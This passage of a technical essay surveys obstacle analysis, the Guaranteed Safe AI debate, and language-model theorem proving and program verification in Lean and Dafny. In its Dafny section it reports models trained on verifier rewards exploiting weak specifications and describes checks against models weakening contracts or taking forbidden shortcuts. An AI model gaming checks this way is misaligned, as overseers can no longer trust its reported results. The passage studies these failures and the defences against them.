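Each remedy must also satisfy the second objective, because a condition that is easier to meet on the runway may also be easier to meet by mistake in the air.

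### Domain properties that nobody wrote down

Regression uses only the domain properties on the analyst's list. If nobody has written down that aquaplaning stops wheels from turning, the procedure won't produce aquaplaning as an obstacle.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. In their example, completeness requires a further property, that a plane's wheels turn when it is moving on the runway and the wheels are extended, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Without that property, the completeness procedure leaves an unexplained case in which the wheels aren't turning and none of the three obstacles is present, so the analyst knows to look for another cause.

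But the property used to show that the list is complete can also be false. The left gear at Warsaw was extended, but for several seconds it was apparently either clear of the runway or barely touching it, so its wheels could fail to turn without being blocked or aquaplaning. An analyst who accepted that property would have called the list complete and missed the case where the gear carried too little weight.

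Automated methods have the same limit. Van Lamsweerde describes a method in which a model checker produces a run where the goal fails and another where it succeeds. A learning program then proposes conditions that separate the two runs. The user picks a condition, the program adds its negation to the premises, and the cycle repeats until no failing run remains. The user can add new domain properties in each round, but the final guarantee still depends on the properties in the model.

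The most useful way to find missing properties is to ask domain experts, one condition at a time, what else must be true for the desired condition to hold. Analysts don't need a rich model to do this. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer informal prompts for any agent that relies on information, such as whether the information could be unavailable, late or wrong. It may be wrong because the provider supplied a false value, something corrupted it on the way, or it is out of date. These prompts take little effort to use but don't guarantee a complete list.

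They suit AI agents well, because an agent knows the world mainly through the results its tools return. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a parallel in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator measured the current to the electromagnet that moved the valve. An agent makes a similar mistake if it treats "refund submitted" as "refund received". A runtime check can catch some of these errors, but only if it measures the result itself rather than the same indirect signal.

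An agent could also ask a language model what might make each of its assumptions fail. Like a language-model judge, this model has general knowledge but may overlook the same facts as the model that wrote the plan. A solver can then test whether a proposed obstacle contradicts the known properties, but not whether it is true of the world. A false obstacle wastes time or adds an unnecessary subgoal. If the model misses a real obstacle, the proof still holds even though the plan is unsafe.

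Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain invariants, which are known to hold in every state (train doors are either open or closed), from domain hypotheses, which are only assumed to hold in particular states (the tracks are in good condition). W is clearly a hypothesis. A proof checker treats both kinds of premise alike, but labeling them helps people decide which to investigate.

### The dispute over world models

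AI safety researchers also disagree about whether anyone can write down enough of the world for a proof to be worth having. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model plays the same role as domain properties in a decomposition.

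Their case doesn't require a perfect model of the world, because a proof still covers the real cases if the model includes uncertainty and allows more behaviour than will really occur. For the A320, such a model might have allowed any depth of water and any permitted landing speed. The proof that reverse thrust is always available on the runway would then have failed, exposing the problem. However, one can prove very little from a model that allows almost any behaviour.

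Andrew Dickson argues against the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as well as the model does. He thinks the most worrying AI threats involve systems too complex to model adequately, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Jackson had raised a related problem in 1997, that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He concluded, more moderately, that engineers should build their descriptions from terms people can reliably recognize and aim for an approximation good enough for the system's working life.

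Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that guarantees hold only relative to a model, but argues they are still valuable because they make the assumptions explicit. The two sides therefore agree about what a proof establishes, but disagree about whether people can make world models good enough for the dangers that matter most.

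The Warsaw accident partly supports both sides. Engineers could have modeled the missing premise, since the physics was well understood and a short calculation would have revealed the problem with the struts. But someone first had to think of connecting the airline's speed limit for wind shear with the load on a shock absorber.

How hard it is to list the exceptions to an assumption depends on the AI agent's task. Jackson notes that the phenomena a computer shares with its surroundings, such as a key press, are already formal, because engineers built the equipment to make them unambiguous. The presence of a record in a database is similarly unambiguous. But whether a customer has received money, or a patient has understood an instruction, depends on events outside the computer, where exceptions are much harder to list.

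## Lean theorem proving: subgoals that must imply the theorem

A mathematical theorem does not depend on events outside the computer, and language models already work under the full entailment condition in mathematics. Since 2025, several systems have let a model split a theorem it can't prove into subgoals. These systems require a machine-checked argument that the subgoals imply the theorem before working on the subgoals.

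### A proof with gaps

These systems use Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks each proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goedel-Code-Prover* that the kernel's verdict holds even if the model that wrote the proof is unpredictable. Lean users also share Mathlib, a large library of definitions and checked theorems that any new proof can use.

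Two Lean keywords make it possible to check a decomposition by itself. "Have" introduces an intermediate statement that later lines may use, and "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Lean treats a statement followed by "sorry" as if someone had proved it, and warns that the proof is incomplete. Here is a sketch of a proof that the product of a natural number and its successor is always even:

```lean
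theorem consecutive (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have even_case : Even n → Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  have odd_case : Odd n → Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact even_case h
  · exact odd_case h
```

The first line states the theorem, which is the objective. The next two lines state the subgoals and leave them unproved. The last three lines derive the theorem from the subgoals, using the Mathlib fact that every natural number is even or odd. That fact serves as a domain property. Lean accepts the sketch, so the theorem holds if both subgoals do.

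Now suppose the author forgets about odd numbers:

```lean
theorem consecutive (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  have even_case : Even n → Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact even_case h
```

Lean rejects this version with an error message that shows the missing subgoal, which is to prove that n(n + 1) is even when n is odd. A solver would instead return a counterexample that someone has to interpret.

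A rejection shows a gap in the argument, but the subgoals may still entail the theorem. As with the OracleLadder milestones, known facts already entail the theorem, so a cleverer last line could make Lean accept the second sketch. In practice, Lean systems handle this by making the model write out how the theorem follows from the subgoals. Li and colleagues also require this derivation to use every subgoal. Their rule is weaker than van Lamsweerde's minimality test, because a derivation can use a subgoal it doesn't need.

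### How Hilbert splits a theorem

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, describe a system that combines two language models. The reasoner is a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version, and the prover is a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. General models are good at informal mathematics but bad at long formal proofs, while specialized provers have the opposite weakness. Given a theorem in Lean, Hilbert works as follows:

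1. The prover writes four complete proofs. If Lean accepts one, Hilbert stops.
2. Otherwise the reasoner searches Mathlib for useful theorems and writes a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language.
3. The reasoner turns this into a Lean sketch, with "have" statements that end in "sorry". It may not use "sorry" in the lines that derive the theorem.
4. Lean checks the sketch, and the reasoner corrects any errors.
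5. The reasoner rewrites each subgoal as a separate theorem with the premises it needs. Hilbert counts the results to make sure that none is missing.
6. The reasoner replaces each "sorry" in the sketch with a reference to the matching new theorem, and Lean checks the result again.
7. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal. If they fail, the reasoner tries to write a short proof. If that fails too, Hilbert splits the subgoal in the same way, down to five levels.
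8. Hilbert joins the proofs of the subgoals to the derivation, which completes the proof of the original theorem.

Lean therefore checks the decomposition twice before Hilbert tries to prove any subgoal. Proving one hard subgoal can take thousands of model calls, all of which would be wasted if the subgoals together did not imply the theorem.

The second check is necessary because step 5 changes the subgoals. Inside the sketch, a subgoal can rely on everything stated above it, but a separate theorem has only the premises that the reasoner gives it. If the reasoner adds a premise that the sketch can't supply, Lean rejects the derivation.

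Davis (2025) presents a similar, independently developed system in *Gödel's Poetry*. Its prompt explicitly requires the theorem to be "entailed by" the subgoals, possibly with some connecting Lean code. Lean then checks whether the model has met this requirement. If six rounds of correction fail, the system returns to an earlier theorem in the tree and splits it differently.

In one of Davis's examples, a sketch passes without really decomposing the theorem, which is that for every n there is a prime greater than n. GPT-5 proposed five subgoals. The first two are the same statement under different names. The third is that the product of all primes up to n, plus one, has a prime divisor, and the fourth is that any such divisor is greater than n. The fifth restates the theorem, and the derivation is a single line that cites that subgoal.

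Lean would accept that sketch whatever the first four subgoals were, because the fifth restates the theorem. The system combines the first four only when it proves the fifth, which may use them as premises. The final proof is still sound, since the system has to prove the fifth subgoal, but passing the check is no evidence that the other four are enough to prove the theorem. The model may be following its prompt, where the sample sketch also ends with a subgoal that restates the theorem.

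### Starting from a failed proof

A third system makes its decompositions by cutting the errors out of a failed proof. Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *MechMath* that a failed proof is often mostly right, so throwing it away and planning again wastes good work. Their system first writes a full Lean proof and tries for several rounds to fix the errors. If some remain, a program called the Sorrifier finds the innermost failing "have" statement, replaces its proof with "sorry", and runs Lean again. It makes one change at a time because a single mistake can trigger many later error messages, most of which disappear once the mistake is removed.

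The process ends when Lean accepts the remaining text, which then derives the theorem from the statements marked "sorry". Those statements become the subgoals, so the repair also ensures that the subgoals entail the theorem.

The method can also produce a useless decomposition. When an error lies outside any "have" statement, the Sorrifier cuts the proof off at that line and puts "sorry" in place of everything still to be proved. If the error comes early, almost the whole theorem may end up in one subgoal. MechMath therefore checks whether splitting a subgoal just reproduces it. If so, it goes back to attempting a full proof, and it gives up after a set number of retries.

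### Subgoals that imply the theorem but are false

None of these checks establishes that the subgoals are true. Suppose we replaced both subgoals in the sketch above with the claim that every natural number is even. The theorem would follow and Lean would accept the sketch, but nobody can prove that subgoal because it is false. Li and colleagues give the example of a lemma stating that a list is empty and has a length greater than zero, a contradiction that implies any theorem.

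Realistic cases are harder to spot. Davis's sample sketch proves by induction that n² ≤ n! for every n ≥ 4. One subgoal is that, for every k ≥ 4, if k² ≤ k!, then (k + 1)² ≤ (k + 1)!. Suppose a model leaves out the condition k ≥ 4. The theorem still follows from the subgoals, because this one is now stronger, but the subgoal is false for k = 1, since 1² ≤ 1! but 2² > 2!. Hilbert's second check can't detect a missing premise of this kind, because removing a premise never weakens a subgoal.

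In mathematics, a false subgoal usually contradicts known facts, unlike the wheel assumption in the Warsaw example, which was false but consistent with everything the analyst had written down. For example, a consistency test would reject "every natural number is even" because 1 is odd. But no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it contradicts the rest of mathematics, so the systems rely on partial filters.

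When Hilbert's prover has failed four times on a subgoal, its language-model reasoner judges whether the subgoal is true, provable and properly stated. If not, Hilbert returns to the sketch with the reasoner's explanation. The prover goes first because it takes less compute and because a proof shows that the subgoal is true. Varambally and colleagues report that the reasoner often finds missing premises and errors caused by Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a subgoal that is true on paper may be false in Lean.

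The judge's mistakes only waste effort. Hilbert may use up its budget trying to prove a false subgoal that the judge approved, or discard a usable sketch because the judge rejected a true subgoal. Neither mistake can make Hilbert output a false theorem as proved, because a finished proof contains no "sorry".

Li and colleagues check subgoals with tests instead of a judge. Their Goedel-Code-Prover proves that small programs meet their specifications, for example that a function returns the one number in a list that appears only once. Subgoals about such programs concern concrete lists and numbers, so a computer can evaluate them on specific inputs. The quickcheck tool tests each subgoal on up to 1,000 random inputs, and the system discards the whole decomposition if any subgoal fails. A subgoal that is false only for rare inputs can still pass.

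A decomposition can also be valid and no easier than the original theorem. Li and colleagues measure difficulty by counting the operators in a statement, such as "and", "for every" or the length of a list. With d(O) for the count in the theorem and d₁ to dₖ for the counts in the subgoals, the score is:

- d̄ = T · log(exp(d₁/T) + … + exp(dₖ/T))
- score = 1 − d̄/d(O), or 0 if that is negative

The first formula gives a number slightly above the largest count, and T controls how much the smaller subgoals add to it. The score is also 0 if Lean rejects the derivation or quickcheck finds a counterexample. In the paper's example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into subgoals with 7 and 8. If T is 1, d̄ is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. If the only subgoal is the theorem itself, the score is always 0.

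Li and colleagues use the same score as the reward when training their model to decompose and later to rank candidates. On Verina, a benchmark of 189 programs, the score was a good predictor of which problems the system would prove. A randomly chosen proved problem had a better score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time.

The operator count doesn't carry over to ordinary mathematics. Li and colleagues applied it to 32 decompositions that people had written for existing Lean theorems. By this measure, the decomposition was an improvement in 9 of the 14 cases about program correctness and in none of the other 18, which included well-known theorems such as Lagrange's. A good mathematical lemma may be longer than the theorem it helps to prove.

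Across three benchmarks, Lean rejected 45–59% of the decompositions that the model proposed because the derivation failed. This is some evidence of how often a model's subgoals don't entail the objective, although the figure also includes clumsy or malformed derivations from subgoals that would have sufficed. Separately, quickcheck found at least one false subgoal in 32–46% of runs.

Some of those false subgoals may have been unavoidable. Quickcheck also disproved 47 of the 427 benchmark theorems, which means that in those cases the program and its specification did not match. Any set of subgoals that entails a false theorem must include at least one false subgoal.

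### What decomposition adds and what it costs

Researchers usually test these systems on competition problems already translated into Lean. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems at high-school level. PutnamBench has 660 problems from the 1962 to 2024 editions of the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition.

Hilbert proved 99.2% of the miniF2F problems. On PutnamBench it proved 55.9% with one attempt per problem and 70.0% with repeated attempts, whose number Varambally and colleagues didn't track. In an earlier study that they cite, human graders found that general models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench informally, so the formal results were getting close to the informal ones.

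These totals don't show how much of the success comes from decomposition. The following comparisons come closer.

| Test | Without decomposition | With decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert on miniF2F | 75% (prover alone, 4 attempts); 92.2% (prover alone, 8,192 attempts) | 99.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover's method on Verina, with GPT-5.2-Pro to decompose and Gemini-3-Flash to prove | 19.6% (Gemini-3-Flash alone) | 54.4% |
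| The same method, with GPT-OSS-120B for both tasks | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| MechMath on four Putnam problems, at most 128 model calls each | 0 of 4 (new attempts from scratch); 3 of 4 (repeated repairs) | 4 of 4 |

In the first row, the jump from 75% exaggerates the effect of decomposition, because Hilbert makes far more than four calls and adds a strong general model. The prover's 92.2% after 8,192 attempts is a fairer baseline, because Hilbert's hardest miniF2F problem took about 11,300 calls. The second row has a similar flaw, since only the decomposed version uses GPT-5.2-Pro. The third row uses the same model in both versions, and the rate still more than doubles, though the decomposed version also had more computing time.

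MechMath's test keeps the number of calls equal but covers only four problems. Repeated repair without decomposition solved three of them, which suggests that Lean's error messages account for much of the gain. Decomposition solved the fourth, and for the hardest of the other three it reduced the cost from $55.70 to $19.90 and the time from 518 minutes to 114.

Decomposition also depends on the model that does it. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the open model gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert proved 13.3% of PutnamBench, about the same as the prover could do without Hilbert. In 87% of the failures, gpt-oss-120b never produced a usable sketch. With Gemini, only 27% of failures were of this kind, and the largest group, 45%, were cases where Hilbert had a good sketch but couldn't prove a subgoal. A strict check is therefore of little use when the model can't write subgoals that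 pass it.

MechMath gives the clearest results on problems that no model could have seen in training. Qiu and colleagues tested it on the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025. Gemini alone proved none of them in 32 attempts. MechMath proved 11, at an average of $18.50 and 114 minutes per solved problem, and a simpler version proved 9 for about $10 each. MechMath failed to prove the remaining problem within a $100 limit, but another system, Numina, proved it at a cost of $1,000.

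The proofs are also long and take a lot of computation. On PutnamBench, Hilbert's successful proofs averaged about 1,450 lines, and each took an average of 24.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 5,352 model calls. The median was 817 calls, so a few very hard problems account for most of the total. Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of its 427 problems, while the best rival proved 23.8%, but it ran up to 32 searches of 30 minutes for each problem. On Verina, a single search succeeded 29.1% of the time, and 32 searches succeeded 68.8% of the time.

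### Why mathematics is a favourable case

The theorem is given as a formal statement, so the systems don't have to interpret it. Benchmarks can still contain mistakes, and MechMath found four faulty problems among 40 in the ProverBench set. Gödel's Poetry also accepts theorems in plain English, but it then relies on a language model to judge whether the Lean version is faithful, and this check is weaker than any that follows it.

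Mathlib supplies the background facts, as domain properties do in an agent's plan. The kernel has checked the proof of every theorem in it, so a Mathlib theorem can't fail under unexpected conditions, such as a wet runway, the way a domain property can. Searching the library for relevant theorems also saves effort. When Varambally and colleagues switched off this search, Hilbert's success on miniF2F fell from 99.2% to 97.9%, and the reasoner made 862 calls instead of 548 on problems that needed splitting.

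Proofs about programs already lack part of this advantage. Li and colleagues explain that each program defines its own functions, and no library contains facts about them, so the system has to prove even simple properties from scratch. Language models can also learn from textbooks and online discussions how people break up mathematical proofs, but hardly anyone writes about how to break up a proof that a program is correct.

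An agent's plan differs in a more basic way, because its subgoals are claims about the world that Lean alone can't prove. One could write the repaired refund plan as a Lean sketch, and Lean would confirm that every customer gets the money back if the list covers every customer, the agent submits each refund, and submitted refunds arrive. The first two statements would keep their "sorry" until the agent had acted, because only queries and payments can make them true. The third would always keep it, because no proof in Lean can show that a bank will pay.

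## Verified programs in Dafny: sound parts, unsound wholes and the cost of proof

A program splits its task into functions, much as a Lean sketch splits a theorem into statements to prove. Functions are pieces of code that each do one job and can call one another. Proving the whole program correct requires showing that each function does its job and that the jobs together achieve the program's purpose. Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, has a built-in verifier that checks both.

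### How contracts divide a proof

Each function in a verified program has a contract. The keyword "requires" introduces a precondition, which must hold for the function's inputs, and "ensures" introduces a postcondition, which must then hold for its output (Breen, Letson and colleagues, *AxDafny*, 2026). Dafny turns these conditions into formulas and passes them to a solver.

When one function calls another, Dafny must prove the called function's precondition and may then assume its postcondition. If the called function is a method, in Dafny's terms, the verifier ignores its code when checking the call, so it can check a large program one method at a time.

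Suppose a shop wants to return whatever a customer paid above the price. One method works out the refund, and another calls it to settle the order:

```dafny
method Overpayment(paid: int, price: int) returns (refund: int)
  requires 0 <= price <= paid
  ensures refund <= paid
{
  refund := paid - price;
}

method SettleOrder(paid: int, price: int) returns (kept: int)
  requires 0 <= price <= paid
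  ensures kept == price
{
  var refund := Overpayment(paid, price);
  kept := paid - refund;
}
```

Dafny accepts Overpayment, because subtracting a price that isn't negative can't give more than the customer paid. It rejects SettleOrder, because it can't prove that the shop keeps exactly the price. Yet both methods meet their contracts on every permitted input. If a customer pays 20 for an item that costs 12, for example, the refund is 8 and the shop keeps 12.

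The fault is in the contract between Overpayment and SettleOrder. Overpayment's postcondition guarantees only that the refund is at most 20. A refund of 0 satisfies this, but the shop then keeps 20 instead of 12. In planning terms, Overpayment's postcondition is the subgoal, SettleOrder's postcondition is the objective, and the refund of 0 is a counterexample to the claim that the subgoal entails the objective.

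A stronger postcondition repairs the proof:

```dafny
  ensures refund == paid - price
```

Overpayment also meets this contract, with its code unchanged. Dafny can now prove that the shop keeps paid − (paid − price), which equals the price, so it accepts both methods.

Rejecting the program makes sense even though it works, because the weak contract would let another programmer replace the body of Overpayment with one that always returns 0. Dafny would still accept that method, and customers would get nothing back. Under the strong contract, Dafny rejects the replacement as soon as it checks Overpayment.

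Contracts can also be too strong. If Overpayment's postcondition required a refund of everything the customer had paid, Dafny would reject Overpayment itself. An impossible precondition is harder to notice. A method that requires its input to be both positive and negative meets any postcondition, just as contradictory premises entail any objective. Dafny rejects any reachable call to such a method, but nothing exposes the mistake if no other code calls it. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023), a post on the language's blog, describes a feature that tracks which assumptions each proof used, which helps users find results that follow only from a contradiction. The feature performs part of van Lamsweerde's consistency test.

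Dafny also lets a programmer declare a function whose code is outside the program. Dafny then assumes, without proof, that the function meets its contract. A Dafny proof would have to treat an AI agent's tools this way, so a refund tool's contract would be as open to doubt as D2, the assumption that submitted refunds arrive.

### DafnyCOMP: contracts that don't fit together

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of language models in Dafny. It took more than 750 verified programs, left their contracts unchanged, and removed the hints that the verifier needs. The most important hints are loop invariants, conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop. The best model restored enough hints to verify 68% of the programs.

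Researchers soon began to doubt that this score measured general ability. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model fine-tuned on Dafny code beat far larger commercial models on DafnyBench. This result made the model's developers suspect the benchmark, and they proposed a new one made of programs with several functions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed it as DafnyCOMP in *Local Success Does Not Compose*.

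Xu and colleagues built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They chose fairly complex Python functions from a collection of programming puzzles.
2. They chained two to five functions together, so that the output of one became the input of the next, and tested the result.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet translated each program into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections from the verifier. This produced 564 verified programs from 1,200 attempts, and the researchers kept 300.
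4. They deleted the contracts and asked 13 models to write them again so that the whole program would verify.

Nearly all the answers were valid Dafny, but hardly any verified. With eight attempts per program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 7%, Claude 4 Sonnet on 3.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2%. None of the other ten models exceeded 1%. Xu and colleagues give the average as 3.69%, compared with over 58% on benchmarks of single functions.

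The 3.69% appears to be wrong, since the paper's results for the 13 models average about 1.3%. The abstract of the conference version, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), no longer includes that figure. That version has 400 programs, 100 of which have a more complicated structure than a chain. On the chains, the best model reached 2% and most stayed below 1%.

The fall is large either way, but composition isn't the only difference between the benchmarks. In DafnyBench, models get the contracts and write the hints, whereas in DafnyCOMP they write the contracts. DafnyCOMP's programs also need more than three times as many annotations. A cleaner comparison would have the same models write contracts for the same functions, first separately and then in a chain.

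Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures into categories with an automated analysis, and checked a tenth of them by hand:

| Category | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fragility | 39.2% | One function's contract doesn't guarantee what the next function needs |
| Mismatch between code and proof | 21.7% | The contract or a loop invariant contradicts the code |
| Unstable reasoning | 14.1% | An argument by induction breaks down, or nothing shows that a loop ends |
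| Other | 25.0% | Syntax errors, time limits and the rest |

Only specification fragility is clearly a failure of composition. The paper's example is a function that adds the digits of a number. Its code is correct, but its contract doesn't state that the sum is at least zero. The next function requires an input of at least zero, so the chain fails to verify. An agent's plan has the same gap if one step produces a list of orders, the next step needs a list without duplicates, and nobody has stated that the first step removes them.

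The mismatches and the unstable reasoning could also occur in a program with one function. In one case a model asserted that 0 ≥ 1 in otherwise sensible code. So perhaps two failures in five resemble a decomposition whose subgoals don't entail the objective.

Xu and colleagues conclude that current model architectures can't reason about composition. Their evidence is that extra attempts helped little and that models trained for reasoning did no better. But Claude 4 Sonnet had written the benchmark's verified programs in the first place, and 47% of its translations succeeded when it could respond to the verifier's errors. The tasks aren't equivalent, because the translator could also adjust the code. Still, the contrast with its 3.3% suggests that feedback from the verifier matters a great deal. (The conference version reports that the difficulty persists when models get more computation,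 so feedback may not be the whole explanation.)

Nobody seems to have published DafnyCOMP results for models released in 2026, but newer models have written much larger Dafny programs whose parts fit together.

### Finding the proof

Verification involves three separate tasks: writing the specification, finding the proof, and maintaining both when the program changes. Success rates for language models mostly measure how often they find the proof, because the benchmark usually supplies the specification.

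The usual benchmark for human proof effort is seL4, a small kernel, the core of an operating system that controls everything else. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had verified its roughly 8,700 lines of C code with about 200,000 lines of proof, or some 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof took around 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives a more typical range of 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code.

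Sixteen years after seL4, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this work off-the-shelf models could do. "Vericoding" here means writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The model normally gets five attempts and sees the verifier's errors after each failure. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean.

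The 82% combines the successes of several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 67.5%, according to Wizwand's leaderboard *Dafny Code Synthesis on Dafny Benchmark Overall Vericoding (aggregate)* (2026). The rates can't be used to rank the three languages, because the tasks differ. Most tasks in the benchmark require a single function, but almost two-thirds of the usable Lean tasks came from a collection that can require several functions and a proof that they work together.

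By 2026, developers were running models inside software that manages repeated attempts. In AxDafny, one such system, a model proposes a complete file, and simple text checks reject forbidden shortcuts. Dafny then verifies the file, and another model checks for subtler cheating. Any problems found are sent back to the first model, along with notes on earlier attempts, for up to 20 rounds. On DafnyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 68.5% of the programs with a single attempt, about the same as the best result of 2024. Within AxDafny, it succeeded on 92.7%. *DafnyPro* (2026) had earlier reached about 86% with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly by retrieving hints from a library compiled by people.

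Breen and colleagues also translated 250 competition problems into Dafny, leaving the model to write both the program and the proof. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in one attempt. AxDafny solved 56.4% overall, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

In the most ambitious example, *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms. Most concern graphs, which are networks of points and links. Over several months, the team produced about 74,500 lines of Dafny, including some 2,400 lemmas (auxiliary statements with their own proofs). As far as the researchers know, two of the algorithms had no previous machine-checked proof.

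In their workflow, Claude first turns the published description into precise pseudocode and a contract, and a human reviews both. Software then locks the contract and every definition it depends on. Claude generates the program, tests it, proposes loop invariants and tries to prove them, while the human monitors progress and sometimes suggests another approach.

Before attempting a proof, the software tests the invariants on random inputs. One test takes a state from a real run, alters it so that the invariants still hold, and executes the loop body. If the invariants then fail, the altered state is a counterexample to the entailment from one pass to the next, and the invariants are too weak for the proof even if they hold in every real run. Wesselink and colleagues also returned to seven claims that the solver could not prove, whichever technique they used to help it, and all seven turned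 out to be false.

Even when every claim is true, the solver may fail because it has too much information to process, so parts of a proof that verify separately may time out together. For one algorithm, the main routine had 36 timeouts until Claude hid most definitions from the solver and revealed each one only where a lemma needed it. This removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by more than 90%. As in Lean, a rejection doesn't prove that the decomposition is wrong.

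Nineteen of the 37 algorithms went from pseudocode to a verified program within one calendar day, and the slowest took 123 days. These figures include long periods when nobody was making progress, so they don't measure working time. The paper doesn't report the hours of human work or the cost of running the models. Another algorithm is still unfinished after more than 16,000 lines.

The results differ in how much the model had to do:

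| Work | What the model received | What it wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | Program and contract | Hints for the verifier | 68% |
| Breen and colleagues, DafnyBench | Program and contract | Hints for the verifier | 92.7% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny tasks | Contract | Program and proof | 82%, several models combined |
| Breen and colleagues, competition problems | Description and contract | Program and proof | 56.4% |
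| Wesselink and colleagues | Published algorithm | Contract, program and proof, with human supervision | 37 algorithms verified, one unfinished |

Language models have clearly made proofs easier to find, but a comparison with seL4 would exaggerate the improvement. The algorithms are famous and probably appear in the models' training data, sometimes with proofs. For one of the hardest, Claude could draw on a detailed proof in another system. seL4 is a kernel, a large piece of custom code that has to work on real hardware. Wesselink and colleagues also did not run a comparison with human experts, and they leave existing software for future work.

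### Writing the specification

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if the contract is wrong. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified solutions to the easy and medium problems through the original competition tests, and only 38 of 127 passed. The rest ran out of time or memory, though none gave a wrong answer. The proofs were sound, but the contracts didn't fully express the objective. They required a correct answer but had no speed requirement, so the models wrote programs that were easy to verify and slow to run. Part of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python.

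A model can also learn to exploit such gaps. Tan trained models by rewarding them whenever Dafny accepted their programs, and the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After he removed the faulty tasks and let the models respond to errors, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

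Specifications often contain mistakes even after experts have approved them. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to help audit CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Their best agent produced a verified program in 92.3% of the cases where the specification was sound, so wrong specifications were a more common problem on this benchmark than missing proofs.

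A specification that is impossible to satisfy is easier to catch than one that is too weak, because testing for consistency requires no knowledge of what the author meant. *WybeCoder* (2026) let models prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and most of the models did so for 12 specifications in the Verina benchmark. A weak specification is consistent, so finding one takes a different method. *MutDafny* (2026) makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the mistake. This method would expose the first version of Overpayment, which still verifies if its body returns 0. The researchers examined some of the surviving changes in real Dafny programs and found five weak specifications, about one in every 241 lines of code.

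Developers must also stop a model from weakening the contract to make its task easier. AxDafny checks that all the original clauses are still there. That check misses added preconditions, which also weaken a contract because the function no longer has to handle some inputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and rejects any clause that the model has added, removed or changed. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) similarly compares the theorem statements, checks that the proof uses no new axioms, and has randomly chosen proofs inspected manually.

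Writing a specification used to be slow even for experts. Tan cites a project in advanced mathematics where a team needed a month to state one key theorem in Lean, before proving it. Models now draft specifications quickly, and the agents in the CLEVER audit wrote arguably valid ones for up to 98.8% of the entries. But someone still has to judge whether a draft is faithful. Sosso and colleagues show that a machine can't settle this by comparing the draft with a reference, because a plain-language request may have several defensible readings, and two correct formalizations of different readings won't be equivalent. An agent's manager would need this kind of review for every new kind of objective.

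### Maintaining the proof when the plan changes

Contracts limit how much work a change causes. If a programmer rewrites the body of Overpayment and keeps its contract, Dafny has to recheck only that method. If the contract changes, Dafny must also recheck every method that calls Overpayment, and some may need new proofs. The same would apply to an agent that replaces one step of its plan. If the agent finds the affected customers in a different way but delivers the same list, the rest of the proof would still hold.

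Changes that affect many contracts can take a lot of work to verify. Klein and colleagues reported that adding one feature to seL4 changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the feature affected so many other parts of the kernel.

There is little evidence that language models have reduced this effort. Wesselink and colleagues warn that a successful proof isn't necessarily readable, and they leave maintainability to future work. Small changes can also make a Dafny proof time out even when the reasoning is still valid. But if a model can easily find a new proof, developers may not need to maintain the old one. They could keep the contract and have the model write a new proof after each change. None of these studies tests how well this works over a series of changes to the same program.

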